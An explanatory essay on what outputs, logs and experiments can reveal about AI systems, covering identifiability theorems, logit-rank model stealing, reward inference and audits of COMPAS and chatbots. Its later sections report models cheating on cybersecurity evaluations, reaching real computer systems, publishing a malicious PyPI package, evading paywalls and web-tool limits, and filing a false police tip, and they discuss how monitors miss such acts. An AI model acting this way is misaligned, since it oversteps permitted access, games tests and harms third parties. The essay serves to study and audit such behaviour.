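Those examples depend on exact coincidences between weights, but others don't. First-layer outputs are never negative, so a second-layer unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias never switches on, and its exact weights don't affect the function. Rolnick and Körding confirm that networks with extra symmetries form a set of positive measure, so randomly chosen weights can produce such a network.

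### Regions, samples and near misses

An investigator may not need to know the whole function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a condition under which two networks of the same architecture that agree on part of the input space must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and therefore agree on all other inputs too. The assumption about the architecture connects the known outputs to the unknown ones, whereas nothing connected the known entries of the lending log's table to the missing ones.

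But even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, and an investigator has only a finite list. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives numerical tests that use such a list to check a weaker property, local identifiability. A network's weights are locally identifiable if no *nearby* weights give the same outputs on the listed inputs, apart from rescaled versions of the original weights.

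The two-unit network shows why this is weaker. At x = 0, 2, 3, 6 and 7, f(x) is 0, 2, 4, 16 and 21. Any small change to a switching point, a slope or the constant added at the end (zero here) alters at least one of the five outputs, so the sample identifies the network locally. Yet the network

5·ReLU(x − 0.4) + 3·ReLU(4 − x) − 12

gives the same five outputs. Its second unit faces the other way, and at x = −1 it outputs 3 where the original outputs 0.

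Measured outputs are also only approximate, and networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different weights. The 2023 paper by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cites an earlier proof that the outputs of a sequence of networks can all approach zero while the weights grow without limit, however one rescales them.

### Final representations of softmax models

Language models and most image classifiers end in a step called softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let f(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer on input x, a list of M numbers, and let g(y) be a list of M weights for each possible output y, such as a token. The score, or *logit*, of y is the product f(x)·g(y), and

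p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′.

Suppose two such models have the same M and give every output the same probability on every input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates and proves a theorem that the models' final representations are then equal up to one invertible linear map, f(x) = A f′(x). The theorem assumes a *diversity condition*. Given a reference input x₀ and a reference output y₀, there must be M inputs whose differences f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and M outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are also linearly independent.

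The proof starts by comparing each output with the reference, which cancels the denominator:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Taking M suitable outputs y gives M equations, written together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The columns of L are the differences g(y) − g(y₀), and the columns of L′ are the same differences for the second model. The diversity condition makes L invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A must also be invertible, because the representations f(x) span all M dimensions and a non-invertible A would confine them to fewer.

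One consequence is that if a linear probe can predict an applicant's postcode from one model's final layer, another linear probe can predict it from the other model's final layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some property of the input. The guarantee does not extend to individual activations, since A can mix them, or to earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

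### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that its conclusion can fail even when the differences are arbitrarily small, using a construction that can be reproduced in a small example.

Suppose M = 2 and there are four labels. The first model places its label vectors around a circle, a quarter-turn apart, in the order cat, dog, ship, truck. The second model does the same in the order cat, ship, dog, truck. In both models, each image's representation has length 1 and points in the direction of the image's own label vector. If the label vectors have length 3, the first model assigns a cat photo a probability of 90.7% for cat, 4.5% each for dog and truck, and 0.2% for ship. The second model swaps the probabilities for dog and ship. If the label vectors have length 12, each 4.5% falls to about 0.0006%, and the two models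 give almost identical outputs.

The representations themselves have not changed. Cat and ship point in opposite directions in the first model but are at right angles in the second. Any linear map would keep them opposite, so no linear map relates the two models, however long the label vectors are.

When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation of this kind, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of how well a linear map matches the representations, where 1 is a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

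The remaining evidence about the representations is in the tiny probabilities. In the four-label example, an investigator who sees only sampled answers would need about 160,000 cat photos, on average, to see the first model answer "dog" once. An interface that returns exact log-probabilities would show the difference after one photo.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found a similar rearrangement. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear match was only 0.55. This is good evidence that similar performance does not imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between these two was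 about 1.1, higher than at the start of the simulation. The researchers had also restricted the final layer to two dimensions, whereas language models have thousands. In their tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A positive result does hold for a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities and so counts rare outputs as much as common ones. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their final representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the representation. For M = 2 the bound is informative when ε is below 0.25, but for a layer 4,096 units wide ε must be below about 0.0001.

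### The width of the last hidden layer

Imagine a language model with three tokens and a last hidden layer of two units, a and b. Let the logits of the three tokens be a, b and a + b. Three prompts might give these values:

| Prompt | a, b | Logit of token 1 | Logit of token 2 | Logit of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 4, −3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

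The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so the 3-by-3 table of logits has rank 2. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the others. More prompts would add rows but not raise the rank, because every row comes from two numbers. In general, the rank of a matrix of logits can't exceed the width of the last hidden layer, and it equals that width if the hidden states and the final weights both use every dimension.

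*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to show that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and to recover their final weight matrices up to a linear map. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer offer the features that result depended on. It also proposes perturbing the logits in a way that depends on the prompt, so that the rank would no longer reveal the width.

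For GPT-2 Small, an openly available model with a width of 768, Carlini and colleagues measured a rank of about 757 and concluded that the model uses only that many dimensions. A model that leaves 11 dimensions unused fails the diversity condition of the linear-map theorem, at least to the precision of the measurement. Nielsen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has far more tokens than dimensions, but a large vocabulary is necessary for the condition and doesn't guarantee it.

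The model's width is an internal property that follows from its outputs alone. Knowing the width does little to identify the mechanism, since models of the same width can compute their answers in entirely different ways.

### When the data suffice but the computation does not

So far, we have assumed that the investigator already knows the complete function. In practice the investigator has to learn it, which can be infeasible even when the data contain enough information. The clearest results concern *hidden Markov models*, which produce a sequence of symbols while moving at random among hidden states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol and the next state.

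Suppose a system writes 100 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise, except that it is flipped 10% of the time. A hidden Markov model with about 400 states can generate these sequences. A few hundred logged sequences contain enough information to determine the subset, but trying every subset would take about 10³⁰ checks. Computer scientists call the task of finding the subset learning parity with noise, and widely believe that no efficient method exists.

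An investigator who can choose the first 100 bits can easily find which of them belong to the subset. To test bit 1, the investigator sets it to 1 and the other 99 to 0. The final bit is then usually 1 if bit 1 belongs to the subset and usually 0 if it doesn't, so the investigator repeats the query 15 times and takes the majority result. Testing all 100 bits this way takes 1,500 queries and has a better than 99% chance of getting every bit right.

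*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) generalised this. In its setting, the investigator can choose the start of a sequence and sample a continuation, as someone does when prompting a language model. The results cover *low-rank* distributions. For each history length, there is a table with a column for every possible history, a row for every possible continuation, and the probability of the continuation given the history in each cell. The distribution has rank S if every such table has rank at most S. A hidden Markov model with S states always has rank at most S.

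If the investigator can obtain exact conditional probabilities, Kakade and colleagues' algorithm learns any low-rank distribution over binary sequences in time that grows polynomially with the rank, the sequence length and the required accuracy. With only conditional samples, their guarantee also required a property called high fidelity, which parity with noise has but some hidden Markov models lack. Liu and Moitra's *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) removed that requirement, so conditional samples are now enough for every low-rank distribution. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an algorithm for models whose logits, rather than probabilities, have low rank, but it needs approximate logits as well as samples.

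These algorithms learn a system's behaviour without learning its mechanism. For example, Liu and Moitra's algorithm stores a small set of reference histories and describes the continuations of every other history as a combination of the reference histories' continuations. It outputs a distribution close to the true one without identifying the hidden states that produced the true distribution.

### Goals

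People also want to know what an AI agent is trying to achieve. An agent's input-output function is its *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each situation. We can think of the policy as the result of two internal parts, a *reward function* that scores outcomes and a *planner* that turns the reward function into actions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any policy. For example, a lending agent that approves only good payers might be maximizing a reward for profit or minimizing a reward for losses. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't reveal which, because the planner could minimize reward in all of them.

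Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior fails because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Another is that it has no preferences and its planner ignores the reward function. Both take hardly more words to describe than the policy itself, whereas a sensible account of the agent's goals and biases takes more. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with the opposite goal. Part of this argument is informal, because simplicity depends on the language of description, and a contrived language could make the sensible account the shortest.

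If the planner is known, behaviour reveals much more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out exactly how much for several planners. Perfect agents are less informative than noisy ones. If an agent always picks apples over pears, we learn only that it prefers apples. The odds that a noisy, *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in value. If it picks apples 88% of the time, apples are worth 2 units more to it than pears, at a standard noise level.

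Even a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward function, because two kinds of change to the reward leave the behaviour the same. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the agent's discount factor. This is like paying the agent to enter a room and charging it the same amount to leave. The second redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 101 and −99.

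Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in the same environment. But if the agent moves to an environment where A happens 60% of the time, the first pair of rewards still averages 1, while the second now averages 21, and other pairs could average any number. Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. So a reward function that perfectly explains an agent's behaviour in testing may not predict what it will do after deployment.

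### World models

With the goal known, behaviour can instead show what the agent has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals and pursues them in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. They assume that for goals with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They proved that the agent's policy then determines the environment's transition probabilities, the chance of each next state after each action, to within

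√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where p is the true probability.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two opposite goals. For example, a robot's push opens a door with unknown probability p. The investigator offers the robot two goals for the next 100 pushes, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times", and the robot's first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks the more likely one. If it switches from the second goal to the first when the investigator raises k to 70, p is about 0.7. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 7 percentage points when n = 101 and about 2 points when n = 1,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if their policies contain no information about these probabilities.

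In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can only partly observe.

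The results on goals and world models start from different information:

| Work | What the investigator has | Assumption about the agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Policy and environment | None | Any reward function is possible |
| Skalse and colleagues | Policy and environment | A known planner, such as a Boltzmann-rational one | The reward function, up to specific changes |
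| Richens and colleagues | Policy for many known goals | Near-best success on multi-step goals | Transition probabilities, within a bound |

Richens and colleagues avoid the perverse planner problem by assuming the agent is competent at goals the investigator supplies. That assumption is hard to verify from behaviour alone, because the best possible success rate depends on the environment the investigator is trying to learn about. Their theorem also does not identify the mechanism, because it shows that the policy contains the information in a world model but, as they say, not that the agent uses one to plan.

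### Which results apply to large transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which the ReLU theorems don't cover. Carlini and colleagues list several obstacles, including that transformers contain components such as attention, often use functions other than ReLU, and are far larger than any network recovered so far. Transformers also take tokens as input, and because there is nothing between one token and the next, the input can't be changed by the tiny amounts that reveal creases. Complete knowledge of inputs and outputs is also out of reach, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

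The algorithms for low-rank distributions apply to a transformer only if its distribution has low enough rank, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that. The theorem about world models doesn't depend on the architecture, but it assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and a language-model agent working on the open internet doesn't have one. Armstrong and Mindermann's negative result doesn't require any of these conditions, so it applies to a transformer's policy as much as to a person's.

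The two results that fit transformers best concern the last layer. The rank of the true logits is a lower bound on that layer's width. If two models give exactly equal output probabilities and the diversity condition holds, their last-layer activations are the same up to a linear map. A large transformer has dozens of earlier layers, and none of these theorems determines what happens in them.

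## What studies of real logs have found

Records of deployed systems usually cover only the cases that occurred and include only some of the inputs, so investigators fill the gaps with assumptions about how the system works. Two examples from before chatbots show how much their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its evidence was a comparison of error rates and a regression, a formula fitted to predict the score from race, age, sex and criminal history. Race had a large effect on the predicted score even among people of the same age, sex and criminal history.

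Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, rejected the claims of bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected to the regression for a different reason, that it assumed the score changes linearly with age. If the score actually falls steeply among young adults and more slowly later, a straight line is too low for the youngest defendants. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than White ones, so the regression could then attribute some of the effect of age to race.

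Rudin and colleagues wanted to find out how COMPAS scores depend on age, but many of the inputs were unlogged. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up the defendant's age, their age at first arrest, and several subscales computed from a questionnaire. They had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the score for violent crime. A model fitted only to the available data would have mixed the effect of age with the effects of any missing answers that vary with age.

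Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. In the documented formula, only the two age variables can lower a score. Someone whose first arrest is the current one, and who gets zero on every subscale, therefore has the lowest possible score for their age, and the missing answers don't matter. If the formula were linear, these minimum scores would lie on a straight line. But in their fitted curve, the minimum general score falls by 0.56 points between the ages of 20 and 30, and only 0.21 points between 50 and 60.

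This works only if the records contain someone with zero on every subscale at most ages. The researchers could check this only for the items they had. They fitted the curve for the general score to 100 people, so there can't have been many at each age. A linear formula that drops 0.56 points per decade could produce the same curve if the lowest-scoring 60-year-olds happened to get 0.35 points more from the questionnaire than the lowest-scoring 50-year-olds. A curved formula seems more likely, but the records don't rule out a linear one.

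The evidence on race is weaker. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the general score and used four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by less than 3%, so each model that used race had a counterpart without it that was almost as accurate. This undermines ProPublica's inference, because a well-fitting formula that includes race doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race. The result doesn't show that COMPAS is independent of race either. For example, a missing question about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage could be a proxy for race or poverty. The researchers expected race to be highly correlated with the missing subscales. If it was, and those subscales mattered, adding race should have improved the predictions more, but the researchers didn't have the answers they needed to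 check the correlation.

Rudin and colleagues mention a separate analysis of every model that approximates COMPAS well, which looked for the models that depend most and least on race. This applies the idea of an identified set to a real system. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) describes ProPublica's findings as "not validated". That is a fair description of the regression, but Rudin and colleagues say that their own hypotheses can't be verified either, except by the designers of COMPAS.

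The records also include people with long criminal histories who received the lowest possible risk score. If only age can lower a score, this should happen only if somebody entered the data wrongly or the calculation left some of it out. Without the formula and the data the county entered, outsiders could not tell which of these had happened, or whether the formula differed from its documentation.

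### A health-care algorithm with a known target

Knowing how a system was trained can settle more questions about it than a better analysis of its outputs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, which automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

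The algorithm did not receive race as an input. The scores and illnesses alone would fit several explanations. For example, the algorithm might have inferred race from other inputs, or the insurance claims it used might have omitted more of Black patients' illnesses. But Obermeyer and colleagues also knew that the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a substitute for how much care the patient needed.

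Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar costs. Among the 5% with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient, whether or not it can represent race.

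The researchers then trained three algorithms of their own in the same way, again without race, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. These algorithms were not the manufacturer's, but the results, together with the known target of the manufacturer's algorithm, are strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity.

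This explains why training produced a biased score. It doesn't reveal the algorithm's internal steps, such as how it weighs a diagnosis against last year's bills. It also doesn't explain why Black patients' care costs less. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss barriers such as transport and child care, and patients' distrust of doctors, but their data don't separate these possible causes. They write that without access to the training data, the target and the prediction method, outsiders "can only guess as to the actual mechanisms" behind such disparities.

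### What chatbot usage logs measure

Studies of chatbot logs have far more cases, but most examine what people use the system for. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for this. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from the tool's results, describes the tool's stages. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The tool groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a language model grades each cluster's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

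The output estimates which kinds of request are common. It describes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but contains little about P(y | x), how the model responds to them. The steps that protect users also remove details that an investigator of the model would want. Cluster summaries can't be used to compare the answers to two nearly identical requests, and a malfunction that affected 30 conversations could disappear along with its cluster.

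Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) also looked at outputs in *Values in the Wild*. They catalogued the values that Anthropic's model Claude expresses in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. A catalogue like this describes what the answers express, but doesn't establish what drives them. Suppose Claude's answers about medicine urge caution three times as often as its answers about cooking. Claude might be applying a general concern for safety, repeating a stock phrase it learned for medical questions, or echoing worries that users raised. An investigator could use the log to help test the last explanation by looking separately at conversations in which the user raised no worry. Distinguishing the first two would probably require sending Claude unusual requests, such as a medical question with nothing at stake or a cooking question with a hidden danger.

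### Searching transcripts for misconduct

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated network. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model to search the records of such tests for attempts to cheat, meaning actions outside a task's scope or against its rules. It found attempts by every model it examined. Common methods included looking up solutions on the internet and attacking computers other than the target, such as the one the model was running on.

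AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its misses by running it on cheating that people had already found by hand. People find blatant cheating more easily than subtle cheating, so the monitor could well miss a larger share of the attempts that nobody has found. If the monitor flagged 10% of runs and caught 80% of the known examples, the true rate would be 12.5% assuming those examples were typical, and higher if the monitor missed more of the others. False alarms inflate the measured rates, so the figures are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare.

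More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI infers that the details of training shape the behaviour. This is plausible, but models from different developers differ in many ways at once, including how much of their reasoning outsiders can read. AISI had only partial access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which may have made their cheating harder to spot. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them didn't help much.

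Rarer behaviour requires much larger searches. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August they discovered that this set was incomplete and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

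Finding the four known incidents again is a rather weak test of the search. A method with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been unusually easy to recognise.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of less severe behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

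On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic may have known about the tip for some time before then, so detection took at most 81 days.

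There are at least three possible explanations for why Claude submitted the form. Claude may have taken the page for practice material, it may have recognised a real police form and treated its instructions as permission, or it may never have considered whether the form was real. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly disclosed two incidents involving its agents for which it had records of what happened but no satisfying explanation of why.

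Anthropic initially said that Claude attacked real targets in the July incidents because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Written reasoning is one of the model's outputs, and it may not include whatever produced the action.

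The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install code. The model clearly labeled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times in that long transcript. The transcript therefore contained very little evidence of what the model would do if it thought its target was real, which is a problem of missing support. Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.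 The model's belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have played some part, but the explanation was not as simple as it seemed from the transcript.

### Natural experiments inside logs

Logs sometimes contain a change that works like an experiment, although nobody made it for the investigator. Social scientists call this a natural experiment. What the investigator can infer from it depends on what changed and whether anything else changed at the same time.

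The cleanest comparison comes from a randomised rollout, in which a company gives a new version of a model to a random share of its users. Both versions then receive the same mix of requests and unlogged inputs on average, so the difference in their outputs is the average effect of the update on that traffic. If the old version refuses 2% of 10,000 requests and the new one refuses 3% of another 10,000, the update raised refusals by 1 percentage point, plus or minus 0.4.

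This assumes that the assignment was random, that the log records it, and that one user's version doesn't affect what other users ask. With chatbots, the first answer also influences what the user types next, so by the second message the two versions no longer receive the same inputs. An investigator can therefore compare first answers or whole conversations, but not later answers on their own.

Random selection of cases is different from random assignment. The webpages in the Philadelphia case were randomly selected, which could make them a fair sample of the available pages. But pages with a form still aren't comparable to pages without one, because they also differ in subject, length and much else.

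Most version changes reach everyone at about the same time, so an investigator has to compare the periods before and after. The difference is the effect of the update only if the requests and everything else about the system stayed the same. The three overlapping changes to Claude Code show how easily this condition can fail. A comparison group can help, such as customers who still use an older version. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 4% to 7% after an update, while the rate for the older version rises from 4% to 5% over the same weeks. If both rates would have changed by the same amount without the update, the update accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points.

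Giving each version the same inputs prevents changes in requests from affecting the comparison, but the evidence then no longer comes from the log alone. Anthropic built a simulated task modelled on the incidents and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the differences between the models on that task, so it can't show which difference mattered. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training data, but it suspects that newer training environments reduced the tendency to interpret evidence in a biased way. Adding more environments designed for alignment training did reduce that tendency on a separate test, which supports this explanation.

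Running one prompt repeatedly, with the same model version and settings, shows how the model's outputs vary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs in an AISI evaluation. If the runs were independent and had the same setup, the underlying rate is probably between 11% and 35%. At the observed rate of 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

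Resampling can also show that a single transcript is unrepresentative. When Anthropic resampled from the transcript of another of the July incidents, an internal research model continued its attack in most of the runs. In the original run, it had stopped as soon as it identified the target as real, which looked like evidence of a reliable safeguard. However, Anthropic notes that repeated samples from the same action are highly correlated, so adding more does little to improve an estimate for the transcript as a whole.

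A single long transcript can also contain a natural experiment. In the transcript of the PyPI incident, software twice replaced the text the model was working from with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic's researchers interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this fell from between 5% and 25% to almost zero after the first compaction, and stayed near zero until the second, after which it jumped to about 40%. The outside world presumably didn't change at the second compaction, so the new text probably caused the jump, although the jump doesn't show which part of the text mattered. Shortening the text can't be the whole explanation, because the first compaction also shortened it and the share fell.

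## Experiments that change the input

Compaction replaced much of the PyPI transcript at once. An investigator who can send inputs to a model can instead change one sentence, keep the rest and compare the results. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) develops a way to do this for Google's advertising, which outsiders can't inspect or control, and the same steps apply to a chatbot.

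The investigator chooses a factor to vary, such as whether a visitor has shown an interest in cars, and builds units that differ only in that factor. Tschantz and colleagues used fresh browser sessions with separate cookies as their units. To test the effect of an interest in cars, the investigator would have some sessions visit car websites before loading a news page with ads, and have others go straight to the news page.

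The experimenter assigns scripts to sessions at random, because otherwise a trend over time can look like an effect of the script. Sweeney searched Google for people's names over a month and found that characteristically Black names brought up more ads with the word "arrested" than characteristically White names did. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Sweeney didn't report how she assigned names to sessions, so a change in Google's ads during the month could in principle have affected one group of names more than the other, though they had no reason to suspect that it did.

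The investigator also has to repeat each script, because ads vary from one page load to the next even for the same visitor. Guha and colleagues, whose work Tschantz and colleagues analyse, measured this variation by posing as one visitor twice and as a different visitor once. They counted a difference between the two visitors only if it was larger than the difference between the two runs as the same visitor.

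The last step is a permutation test. Suppose four of eight sessions, chosen at random, include visits to car websites and then get 6, 7, 8 and 9 car ads. The other four get 3, 4, 5 and 6. The averages differ by 3. If the visits had no effect, the eight counts would have been the same whichever four sessions were chosen. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four sessions, and only two give a difference of 3 or more (9, 8 and 7 together with either of the sixes). The probability of so large a difference by chance is therefore 2/70, or about 3%.

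This test requires no theory of how Google picks ads, and it remains valid if sessions influence one another, which many standard tests assume never happens. Tschantz and colleagues found signs that sessions do influence one another. In one trial, sessions that ran alone received 37 different ads in total, while sessions that ran alongside seven others received 25. Three further trials gave the same pattern.

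A positive result applies to Google and its advertisers together. Google might tell an advertiser about the visitor's interest, and the advertiser might then change what it sends to Google. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool might answer differently when a question contains a different name, possibly because the search engine returned different pages.

### Systems that cannot be reset

Security researchers say that a system has *interference* if changing a sensitive input, with all other inputs fixed, can change what an observer sees. Tschantz and colleagues proved (Theorem 3) that interference is equivalent to a causal effect of the sensitive input on the visible output, so the methods used in drug trials also work for questions about how a system uses data.

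Their other two theorems are negative. Call a method *sound* if its positive verdicts are never wrong. No black-box method that ever reports interference is sound (Theorem 1). Nor is any black-box method that ever reports the absence of interference, as long as the system has at least two possible sensitive inputs and two possible visible outputs (Theorem 2).

To see why, suppose an investigator searches for a man's name and sees ad A, then searches for a woman's name and sees ad B, and concludes that gender affects the ads. A system that shows everyone A first and B second, whatever they type, would have produced the same record, and the investigator would have wrongly reached the same conclusion. The argument for Theorem 2 concerns the opposite conclusion, that gender has no effect. For any record from which the investigator draws that conclusion, some other system would produce the same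 record for those searches but respond differently to searches that the investigator didn't make.

The first argument works only because the investigator never sees two runs from the same starting point. Google's system changes between searches, and an outsider can't change it back. If the investigator could reset it before the second search, a system that ignores what people type would have to show the same ad both times, so seeing ad A and then ad B would rule out the possibility that Google's system ignores what people type.

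A language model with fixed weights, no memory between conversations and no random sampling always gives the same answer to the same input. If two inputs differ only in a name and get different answers, the model's output must therefore depend on the name. Equal answers prove that the name has no effect only if the pairs cover every possible input. An auditor could check all four possible inputs to the toy lending model, but a chatbot that gives matching answers within each of 10,000 pairs may still give different answers within the next pair.

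Real chatbots only approximate this ideal. The provider may update the model during a test, and a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. An investigator who can't rule these things out needs repeated, randomised runs, and even then can at best claim that the probability of error is small.

### Names on job applications

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in the role of a hiring manager. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

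GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.3. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models.

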